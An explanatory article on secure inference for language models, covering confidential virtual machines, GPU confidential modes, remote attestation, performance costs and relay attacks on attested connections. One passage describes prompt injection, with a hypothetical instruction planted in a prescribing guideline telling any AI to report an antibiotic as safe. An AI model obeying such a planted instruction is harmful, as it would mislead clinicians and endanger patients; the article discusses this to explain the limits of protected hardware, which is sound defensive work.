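# Secure inference and intrinsics for language models

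## What is exposed when a language model runs on someone else's computer

Inference is running a trained model on an input. Secure inference means doing this so that the machines' operators cannot read the prompts, the outputs or the model, or so that a user can check which model and code produced an output. The largest models need more computing power than most organisations own, so users send their text to a company that runs the model for them. The company can normally read all of that text, and often so can the firm that rents it the machines. Methods for secure inference come from hardware design, cryptography and statistics.

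Intrinsics raise a related problem. An intrinsic is a function that programs call to have a model do a narrow job, such as checking that an answer agrees with its sources, through an interface that stays the same when the model behind it changes. Anyone who relies on an intrinsic has to ask who can read its inputs and whether the provider ran the function it promised.

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to know whether a patient on a blood thinner can safely start a certain antibiotic. The hospital's software sends the question to an AI company's model, along with three documents (the patient's discharge letter, recent blood results and the hospital's prescribing guideline). The AI company rents its GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, from a cloud company. When the answer comes back, the software calls a second function to check whether the documents support it.

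### The path of a request

An encryption key is a secret number that software uses to turn readable text (plaintext) into unreadable text (ciphertext) and back. Many systems instead use a pair of keys, so that anyone can encrypt with the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Hashes and digital signatures are used to detect changes and forgeries, not to keep data secret. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

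The hospital's software encrypts its connection with TLS, the protocol web browsers use for secure websites. TLS protects the text only until it reaches the machine that decrypts it, which may not belong to the AI company. For example, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its American and European regional addresses.

*OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for protected inference, describes a typical service as a client, a gateway that reads a request's metadata and picks a free machine, and one or more inference nodes that process the unencrypted text. Real services do more work between the client and the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explains that the company's own software must handle readable text on both an API server, which converts the prompt into tokens and runs most of the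 request's logic, and an inference server, which runs the model. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each with a number from a fixed list. Anyone who has the list can reverse the conversion, so tokenising a discharge letter does not hide its contents.

On the inference server, an ordinary processor, the CPU, prepares work for the GPU, which does the heavy computation. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that the CPU process handles the plaintext and the model's weights before the GPU receives either. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The largest models of the time had hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

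The GPU multiplies numerical representations of the tokens by the weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. At each layer the model also computes two lists of numbers for every token, a "key" (unrelated to encryption keys) and a "value", which later tokens use to take account of earlier ones. The server stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the three documents again for every word of the answer. *OpenPcc* cites work in which researchers reconstructed prompts from this cache, so a prompt may still be recoverable after its text is deleted if the cache remains.

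A GPU usually serves more than one customer at a time. Fetching the weights from memory is slow, but one fetch can serve many requests, so servers group requests into batches. The tests in *OpenPcc* ran up to 64 requests together on a single NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. In a commercial service, the doctor's question may be in the same memory as text from dozens of other customers. Some servers also keep the KV cache of a passage and reuse it when another request begins with the same words. If customers share that cache, attackers can exploit it to learn what others have sent.

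The answer goes back by the same route. The support check then needs the answer and the documents together, so the patient's records are sent a second time unless the server has kept them.

### Where encryption stops

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists AES-256, a standard cipher, for data at rest (on disk) and TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit. These are normal protections for a commercial service, but neither covers data in use, which is the text and numbers in a processor's memory while a program works on them. In the hospital's case, the prompt is unencrypted on the server that ends the TLS connection, on the API server, in the inference server's CPU memory and in the GPU. The GPU's memory also holds the weights and the model's intermediate results, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes, so a scheme that protects only the CPU leaves much of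 this data exposed.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that matrix multiplication needs direct access to a model's inputs and weights and produces its outputs directly, so all three are exposed on the computer that runs the model. Homomorphic encryption avoids this in principle by computing on encrypted data, but they judged it too immature for inference at the necessary scale. *OpenPcc* reports about 0.2 tokens per second for a recent GPU version. Most deployed designs instead leave the data readable to the program and run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area built to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents.

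### Who could see or change what

The hospital's request involves five parties: the user, the model owner, the operator who controls the machines, the hardware maker, and the operator's other customers. One company may fill several of these roles. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how these parties distrust one another. The model owner fears that the operator will copy the weights. The data owner fears that the operator will read the data or that the model owner will misuse it. The operator cannot know whether a customer's software contains malicious code.

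The hardware maker matters because a user who stops trusting the operator has to trust the chip and the signing keys behind it instead. *OpenPcc* objects to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles demanding requests from Apple devices, because Apple both runs the service and makes the hardware used to verify it. When a service runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips in someone else's data centre, the company running it is at least separate from the companies vouching for it.

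The hospital and the AI company might want three guarantees from such a system. To distinguish them, we can write one call as *y = f(W, x, r)*, where *x* is the prompt, *W* the weights, *r* the random numbers that help choose each token, *f* the software and *y* the output.

- **Prompt secrecy:** a given party learns neither *x* nor *y*. The output belongs here because an answer about a patient gives away much of the question.
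- **Weight secrecy:** a given party does not learn *W*.
- **Computation integrity:** the *y* that the user receives really is *f(W, x, r)*, for the promised software and weights and the prompt the user sent.

Each guarantee holds against a particular party, so calling a prompt secret means little without saying from whom. The table shows what is exposed to each party when data is encrypted only at rest and in transit. The hardware maker's row applies once someone relies on a TEE.

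| Party | Prompt secrecy | Weight secrecy | Computation integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (hospital) | Owns the prompt | Can try to infer the weights from answers | Cannot tell which model answered |
| Model owner (AI company) | Can read prompts in its serving software | Owns the weights | Can run a smaller model or different code |
| Operator (cloud company) | Can read prompts in memory | Can copy weights from memory | Can alter the software, the weights or the answer |
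| Hardware maker | Could expose prompts through a flaw or back door | Could expose weights by the same route | Could vouch for software that is not running |
| Other customers | May learn about prompts through shared caches | Can try to infer the weights from answers | Would first have to break out of their own workload |

The table has no column for availability. An operator can always switch the machine off, and both NVIDIA and Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents a protected inference service, leave that risk with the customer. Cohere also concedes that an observer may still see the model's name and the timing and size of requests, even when their content is hidden.

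### One guarantee without the others

Suppose the AI company seals its weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the cloud company's machine, but the hospital's encrypted connection ends at the cloud company's front server, which passes the text along. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the possible designs. The cloud company can then read the patient's records but not the weights. The reverse is just as easy to build. If the hospital loads an openly published model into a TEE, its prompts may be safe from the operator, although anyone can download the weights.

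A prompt can also be kept secret from one company but not from another. *Confidential Prompting* (2024) considers a service that runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine protected as a TEE. The cloud company can't read the prompt, but the AI company's own software inside the machine still receives it as plaintext. If that software writes prompts to a log that the AI company can open, the AI company can read them even when the hardware protection works as intended. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the data owner to be able to confirm what the software is and trace what it does with the data, rather than having to take the model owner's word.

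Integrity is a separate matter. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) protects prompts from a cloud provider that it assumes to be "honest-but-curious", meaning that the provider follows the protocol while trying to learn whatever it can. The argument for assuming honesty is that customers would leave a provider they caught tampering. This is reasonable for crude tampering but less persuasive for model substitution, where the provider serves a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it promised. A slightly worse answer about an antibiotic looks much like a good one, so the customer may never catch the substitution. Integrity is also possible without secrecy. If the model is openly published, the hospital could rerun a sample of its requests on a machine it trusts and compare the results, even though the operator had read every word.

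The support check needs integrity at least as much as the model does. To save money, an operator could return "supported" every time without running the check, and the hospital's records would show no failures.

### Zero data retention, local models and prompt injection

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to keep prompts or outputs after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines it in nearly those terms for eligible customers. Mistral's *Zero data retention* permits storage only for as long as it takes to generate the output, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* rules out storage at rest after the response is returned. These promises about storage don't protect the text while the request runs, when it is in the provider's memory and an intruder or a dishonest employee with enough access could copy it. ZDR alone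 also gives customers no technical way to confirm that the provider deleted their data.

The details of a provider's data retention policy matter for a hospital. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days. Zero data retention (ZDR) takes customer content out of those logs, but OpenAI still retains images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it may hold encrypted KV cache data on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. When a customer uses a schema to specify the format of an answer, Anthropic caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, and it tells healthcare customers to keep patient details out of schemas. For patient data, Anthropic recommends a different arrangement, named after the American health privacy law HIPAA. This arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion.

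Providers can also change their data retention promises. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models, including for organisations that had ZDR, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In August, by contrast, OpenAI presented a new safety system as compatible with ZDR, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By November, Anthropic was letting business customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Metz also reports that OpenAI was alpha-testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even during processing. Of these offers, only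 private inference meets the definition of secure inference given above.

Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking to open models for guaranteed control of their data. Running such a model in the hospital's own server room keeps the data away from the cloud company and the AI company, but prompts may still be exposed on the hospital's computers. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) studied consumer software for running models on a personal computer and recovered the plaintext of prompts after inference had finished, because ordinary processing had left several copies in memory. If the hospital hosts a proprietary model itself, it becomes the operator, and the model owner needs assurance that the hospital cannot copy the weights.

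Secure inference does not defend against text that manipulates the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or a file. *OpenPcc* places both outside its scope, and NVIDIA warns that protected execution does not remove vulnerabilities from the application inside. Suppose somebody has slipped an instruction into the hospital's prescribing guideline telling any AI system to report the antibiotic as safe. A protected machine would keep the guideline secret and run exactly the promised model on it. The model might still obey the planted instruction, and the support check could fail in the same way because it uses the same file.

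## Running a model inside protected hardware

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware must stop outsiders from reading or changing the code and data inside while they are in use. It must also be able to prove to a remote user which software is running there, a process called remote attestation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker, takes this definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body.

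The definition doesn't require encryption. Hardware can protect memory from outsiders by encrypting it, by blocking their requests to read it, or both. CPUs do both, but published accounts differ on whether NVIDIA's GPUs do.

### How a confidential virtual machine isolates memory

A cloud server runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into virtual machines and gives each a share of the memory. An ordinary hypervisor can read all of that memory, so the cloud company could read a hospital's discharge letter held there without exploiting any flaw. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the processor features that NVIDIA's GPUs work with, remove this access but still let the hypervisor start, stop and schedule the virtual machines.

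*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the processor protects a confidential virtual machine's memory. It gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's on-chip memory controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The data is therefore readable inside the processor but not in the memory chips, and a hypervisor that copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

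The processor controls access to each page of memory and checks how addresses map to it, because encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from restoring an old page or swapping two pages. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP over AMD's plain SEV because it protects against attacks on memory integrity. Researchers have found flaws in Intel's and AMD's designs, however, and physical attacks such as TEE.fail target the encrypted memory.

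The virtual machine must exchange data with network cards and disks, which cannot read its private memory. It marks some pages as shared, encrypts its data in private memory and copies the ciphertext into the shared pages, where the devices can read it.

Everything inside the virtual machine is on the trusted side of the boundary, including its operating system and anyone who can log in to it. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) note that an administrator of Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers, can enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges by running one standard command. They address this by releasing secrets only to an application that has passed attestation, and by disabling the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

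Intel's older SGX has a tighter security boundary than TDX because it isolates a single program. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX considerably easier to use, but it requires trusting a whole operating system.

### How a GPU joins the protected area

The confidential virtual machine protects the hospital's text only while it stays on the CPU side. NVIDIA describes its H100, from the Hopper generation, as the first GPU able to extend the protection. The GPU joins in five steps:

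1. The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. The hypervisor assigns the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine.
2. As the GPU boots, its security processors check NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.
3. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory and turns on a firewall. The CPU can no longer reach that region, or most of the GPU's control registers, through PCIe, the connection between the two chips.
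4. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, performs a key exchange with the GPU's firmware. Both sides derive the same session keys without sending them across the connection.
5. A program in the virtual machine checks the GPU's signed attestation report. Other programs can use the GPU only after this check succeeds.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 by reading every position in its 16-megabyte register space, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value other than zero or an error. With confidential mode on, 1,042 positions did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA has not published what those positions contain, so outsiders can't tell whether they matter.

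Suppose the confidential virtual machine has received the hospital's three documents as tokens. The driver encrypts the tokens with a session key and copies them into a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and places the tokens in the protected region, where the GPU computes on plaintext. The answer returns by the same steps in reverse. The cipher, AES-GCM, adds a tag that reveals any change to the ciphertext. Both ends also count their messages, so an old message that an attacker resends fails the check.

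Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue positions and message headers readable in shared memory. An attacker on the host could watch these and perhaps make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues reported the findings to NVIDIA. The path that carries prompts and weights runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, so they could not examine it in the same detail, and their account of it is partly informed guesswork.

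A newer pair of standards, TDISP and IDE, lets the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, with no bounce buffer. The CPU, the GPU and their software must all support it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested.

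### Links between several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so operators split them across several. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. These results depend on the prompt, so an unprotected link could expose information about it.

On Hopper, the multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic too, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. For the generation after that, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

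### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

The H100's main memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sits in the same package as the GPU chip. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext there while the GPU works on them, and Chrapek and colleagues say that the H100 does not encrypt its HBM. The firewall keeps the operator's software from accessing this unencrypted memory.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 adds encryption of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although they did not test one. Asad and Grunseid say in their introduction that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the system encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, the command channel and NVLink.

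Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU and name NVLink encryption as a Blackwell addition, but they do not describe HBM encryption. They mention keys for encrypting "GPU memories" once in passing, but that sentence covers Hopper as well as Blackwell, so it is poor evidence that Blackwell introduced HBM encryption.

According to NVIDIA's release notes, one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts transactions with its external video memory and is limited to one GPU per confidential virtual machine.

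| GPU | GPU memory | Link to the CPU | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Access-controlled; no clear NVIDIA statement that it is encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not applicable in the documented mode |

The firewall matters more than memory encryption against an attacker who controls only the operator's software. Whether the HBM is encrypted matters when the attacker can open the package and probe it. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, and they expect that an attempt would carry a high risk of destroying the chip. A hospital that wants protection against a well-equipped physical attacker should not assume that a B200 encrypts its memory.

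### What the protection costs

Several of the groups that have measured the overhead have a commercial interest in the result. NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. Schambach's co-authors include staff of the cloud provider STACKIT and of Scontain, which makes the protection software used in their test. Chrapek and colleagues are at ETH Zurich, but Intel supported their work and supplied hardware. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), work at Anonym, part of Mozilla.

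The table compares the loss of throughput, the number of tokens a system generates per second.

| Test | Hardware and model | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | Reported as 62.8% at batch size 1 and 35.0% at 64 |
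| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | One B200, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four or eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

The percentages do not all use the same denominator. Wang and colleagues divide by the slower, confidential result to get gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%. Dividing by normal throughput gives the losses in the table. Schambach and colleagues may have also divided by the slower result. At batch size 64 they report a 35.2% longer wait between tokens, which would correspond to a throughput loss of about 26%, not 35%.

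Asad and Grunseid ran the most tightly controlled experiment. They ran each test twice on the same server with the same disks, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection. They measured performance but did not test whether the protection holds, and they excluded startup and attestation time.

Chrapek and colleagues rented confidential and ordinary H100 machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wang and colleagues used Google's cloud and sent requests at a fixed rate, 10 per second for the smaller model and 5 for the larger. Confidential mode raised the average wait for the first token by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger. In a separate test with a fixed number of requests in progress, the larger model stopped improving at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 without protection. Wang and colleagues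 suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity at first, but they didn't measure which part of the system caused the loss.

NVIDIA claims that protected inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is a best-case figure. In NVIDIA's results, the average loss across seven load levels was about 4.9% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% for prompts of 8,192 tokens. NVIDIA used recent software changes to get these results, including some of the fixes that Asad and Grunseid tested.

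### Why larger batches usually lose less

To generate one token for each request in a batch, the CPU sends the GPU a series of small programs called kernels. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because each submission must cross a protected command channel. The extra 12 microseconds are the same whether the kernel serves one request or many.

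These delays add up when a step needs many submissions. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, a batch of eight took 4.51 milliseconds per step without protection and 6.79 with it. The extra 2.28 milliseconds correspond to about 185 submissions.

Suppose protection adds 2 milliseconds to every step. A step takes 4 milliseconds for one request and 20 milliseconds for a batch of 64, because the larger batch requires more arithmetic. Each step produces one token per request.

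| | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Step without protection | 4 ms | 20 ms |
| Step with protection | 6 ms | 22 ms |
| Tokens per second without protection | 250 | 3,200 |
| Tokens per second with protection | 167 | 2,909 |
| Throughput loss | 33% | 9% |

If *t* is the normal step time and *c* is the fixed extra time per step, the throughput loss is *c / (t + c)*. The percentage loss falls because the larger batch takes longer to process, so the fixed 2 milliseconds make up a smaller part of the step. The extra time per token also falls, from 2 milliseconds to about 0.03, but this alone would not reduce the percentage loss.

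Operators can also reduce *c* itself by using CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernels so that the CPU can launch them all with one command. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the CPU launched the kernels separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a full graph. Real serving software often splits the graph at each layer, so it doesn't get the full benefit.

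The 34–39% loss on stock software had a different cause. Serving software normally copies the latest token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for that copy. Larger batches did not reduce the loss, which was 34.4% with 16 simultaneous requests and 38.9% with 64.

Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. In their tests on one GPU, the patched software had a median loss of 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length, and a maximum of 6.5%. Those tests used a 72-billion-weight model, while the earlier 34–39% loss came from an 8-billion-weight model with much shorter steps, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the patch helps on a single workload.

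### Why traffic between GPUs adds to the loss

When several GPUs share the work of each layer, they have to combine their partial results before starting the next one. Encrypting NVLink adds overhead for every byte they exchange. A larger batch increases both the bytes exchanged and the arithmetic, so this overhead does not shrink relative to the computation as a fixed overhead would.

How much encrypting transfers between GPUs slows each step depends on how long the GPUs spend waiting for each other's data. If encryption makes the transfers take 12% longer, a step takes 1.2% longer when the GPUs wait for 10% of it and 7.2% longer when they wait for 60%. Asad and Grunseid measured bandwidth losses of 11–18% for direct copies between B200s. The delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

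Losses were largest when the model read a long prompt and wrote a short answer. The GPUs exchange results for all the prompt's tokens while reading it, but for only one new token per request at each later step. With a 1,024-token prompt on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256 output tokens to 1.1% for 2,048, although single runs varied by about two percentage points. The hospital's support check reads three documents and returns a short verdict, so its loss would be toward the high end if it ran on a large model split across GPUs.

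Using fewer GPUs can reduce the performance loss. When Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s instead of eight, the loss fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and throughput was still 94% of that with eight. Operators can also split the work so that the GPUs exchange less data. In a test of Qwen3.5-397B split this way, the loss fell from 11.1% with 4,000-token prompts to 1.9% with 32,000-token prompts.

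Transfers between the CPU and GPU are much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid recorded speeds of about 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without protection. Loading 140 gigabytes of weights would therefore take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of about 3. This matters little if the weights then stay on the GPU, but a server that keeps moving weights or KV cache data between the two chips is slowed by every transfer. NVIDIA recommends version 3.5.0 or newer of the encryption library OpenSSL, which speeds up these transfers.

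### Running the model on a protected CPU

A hospital that needs only a small model could run it without the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel server processors. On a single processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5–10.7% compared with running directly on the machine, and SGX by 4.8–6.2%. Part of the TDX loss came from using a virtual machine; compared with an ordinary virtual machine, TDX reduced throughput by 3.0–7.0%.

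Spreading a model over two processors raised the TDX overhead to 12–24%. The hardware had to encrypt traffic between the processors, and Intel's software did not keep data close to the processor that was using it.

GPUs are much faster but cost more to rent. At the cloud prices Chrapek and colleagues used, generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on a protected CPU when batches were small, and about the same at a batch size of 128. Longer prompts also reduced the CPU's price advantage, so the hospital would save less by using a CPU once it attached its three documents to every question.

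## How a user checks the protected environment

Over a network, a confidential virtual machine looks like any other server. Before the hospital's software sends the discharge letter, it needs evidence from remote attestation that the machine has its protection switched on and is running the program the AI company described.

### From measurement to encryption key

Attestation starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into the virtual machine. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker has certified. This makes the chip maker the root of trust, the party whose honesty all later checks depend on. The user's software then compares the signed measurement with a reference value, the hash that the service has published for its approved release.

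A matching measurement does not prove that the encrypted channel ends inside the TEE. An attacker between the hospital and the AI company could pass on a genuine report with their own public key, then decrypt everything the hospital sends. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025) therefore require a guarantee that the channel ends inside the TEE. Often, the virtual machine puts a hash of its public key in a spare field of the report before the hardware signs it, and the hospital checks that the hash matches the key it received.

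*OpenPcc* applies these steps to a TDX virtual machine with one H100. The CPU and the GPU come from different makers, and each produces its own signed report, so the design combines the two:

1. At startup, the inference node generates a pair of keys inside the confidential virtual machine. The private key never leaves it.
2. When a client asks for evidence, the node collects a report from the CPU and another from the GPU. It sends both, with its public key, to Intel Trust Authority, a checking service that Intel runs.
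3. Intel's service checks the reports and returns one signed token that covers both. The token contains a hash of the public key and a nonce, a random number used only once.
4. A gateway passes the token and the public key to the hospital's client. The client checks Intel's signature, compares the token's contents with its own policy and recomputes the hash from the key it received.
5. If all three checks succeed, the client uses the node's public key to derive a session key and encrypts the prompt with it.

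A gateway that swapped the public key would fail the client's last check. The gateway also has no session key, so it can only forward ciphertext. To check the token's signature, the client downloads Intel's public key from a web address in the token's header. The client has to accept only Intel's address there, or an attacker could direct the client to a different key.

The prototype's policy is looser than the design suggests. The client rejects machines in debug mode and requires the GPU to have secure boot on and the expected firmware. But it accepts a processor whose status is "OutOfDate", meaning that the operator has not installed the current security updates. In the description of the client, the only CPU measurement it compares is the hash of the virtual machine's firmware, although the security analysis also relies on measurements of the kernel and the application. A client that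 compared only the firmware would accept a node whose operator had changed the serving software to record prompts.

Collecting the evidence took about 2 seconds on a running node, while the client's three checks took 1.5 milliseconds. The gateway therefore keeps each token for up to five minutes and gives it to many clients. Attestation adds about 22 milliseconds per request when spread over 100 requests, and 3.6 milliseconds when spread over 1,000. Because tokens are reused, the client accepts evidence that may be several minutes old. The nonce comes from Intel's service rather than the client, so the client can judge whether the evidence is fresh only by the token's expiry time.

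Each token covers one CPU and one GPU. *OpenPcc* leaves open how a token should describe a model that runs across several GPUs, as the largest models do.

### What a valid report leaves open

Suppose the AI company adds a line to its serving software that copies every prompt into a file the company can read, then builds the new version and publishes its hash as the reference value. The hospital's client would still find a genuine signature, a matching measurement and the right encryption key, because attestation identifies the software but doesn't test whether it is harmless.

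Somebody has to read the source code to find such a line, and then confirm that the running program came from that source. A reproducible build makes the confirmation possible because anyone who compiles the published source with the published settings gets the same program, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. Ordinary builds often differ from one machine to the next because compilers insert details such as dates and file paths.

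Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages, Private Processing, and rated its lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction could be enough to add a back door. Making the builds reproducible is difficult. *OpenPcc* lists tools that make individual layers reproducible, but says that nobody has yet combined them at production scale into one build whose TDX measurement matches across independent rebuilds.

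Transparency logs address the related risk that an operator shows auditors one version of the software and runs another for a particular customer. A transparency log is a public record of every approved release, designed so that its keeper cannot remove or alter an entry unnoticed. Apple publishes each production build of Private Cloud Compute in such a log, and its devices communicate only with machines whose measurements appear there, as the security blog Unmitigated Risk explains. To serve one user a modified build, Apple would have to publish that build to everyone or defeat the attestation. But the log doesn't prevent a harmful release, and it helps only if outsiders examine the entries.

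A log that serves several operators is harder to design than Apple's. It has to accept releases from all of them, allow several versions at once and withdraw a version when someone finds a flaw in it. *OpenPcc* leaves these problems to future work.

The measurement also describes the software as it started. If an administrator later logs in and installs another program, the measurement may stay the same. The *OpenPcc* design therefore removes remote login, the command shell and the package manager from the virtual machine. This makes later changes harder, but an attacker might still alter the running program through a bug in it.

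An ordinary attestation report also does not establish where the machine is. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, note that confidential virtual machines are not designed to withstand physical attacks, so their users rely on a trusted cloud provider to protect the hardware. Two machines with the same processor model and software, one in a guarded data centre and the other on an attacker's workbench, could both produce valid reports.

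### Diverting an attested connection

An ordinary TLS server proves its identity with a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that a public key belongs to a named website. Attested TLS combines TLS with attestation evidence. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two protocols that send the evidence in place of the certificate: Intel's RA-TLS and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. In both, the client learns which software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can redirect the connection to any machine running the same software in a TEE.

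IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) lists two requirements for an attacker to read the data: control over the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world. Suppose an attacker has extracted such a key from a vulnerable processor that has no connection with the AI company. The attacker uses it to sign a report containing the AI company's published measurement and the attacker's own public key, then redirects the hospital's connection. The report passes the hospital software's checks, and the software sends the patient's records to the attacker. The AI company cannot prevent this attack by protecting its own servers, because the exchange doesn't involve them.

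Redirection does less harm if the attacker has no stolen attestation key, because the connection still ends in a genuine TEE that protects the records from other software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that redirection is then dangerous only if the other machine is in a place that allows a physical attack.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness, which remains even if the client has checked the server's identity. In a relay attack, the client accepts evidence from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. The researchers modelled seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, they found that all seven failed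 to prevent relay attacks.

If the report contains only a nonce from the client, an attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine machine, receive a fresh report and present it to the client, as Sardar (2026) illustrates. Including the server's public key in the report stops this version of the attack. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that an attacker who only forwards encrypted traffic then learns nothing, because the keys and the plaintext stay inside the approved virtual machine.

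The attack becomes possible again if the server's temporary private key leaks. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697*, a public vulnerability record, says an attacker needed only that key to relay or divert a session in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. In slides for a July IETF meeting, Sardar (2026) suggests that a key could leak through a software bug, or because another system supplied it to the virtual machine at run time. An attacker might also guess a key made from poor random numbers. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a fault in some AMD processors that returned insufficiently random values while signalling success.

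The attack is harder to carry out because it requires a leaked key. But a leaked server key can also let an attacker impersonate an ordinary TLS server, and users adopt attestation to get protection that ordinary TLS lacks. These protocols don't provide that protection when the key has leaked, which is when users would need it most.

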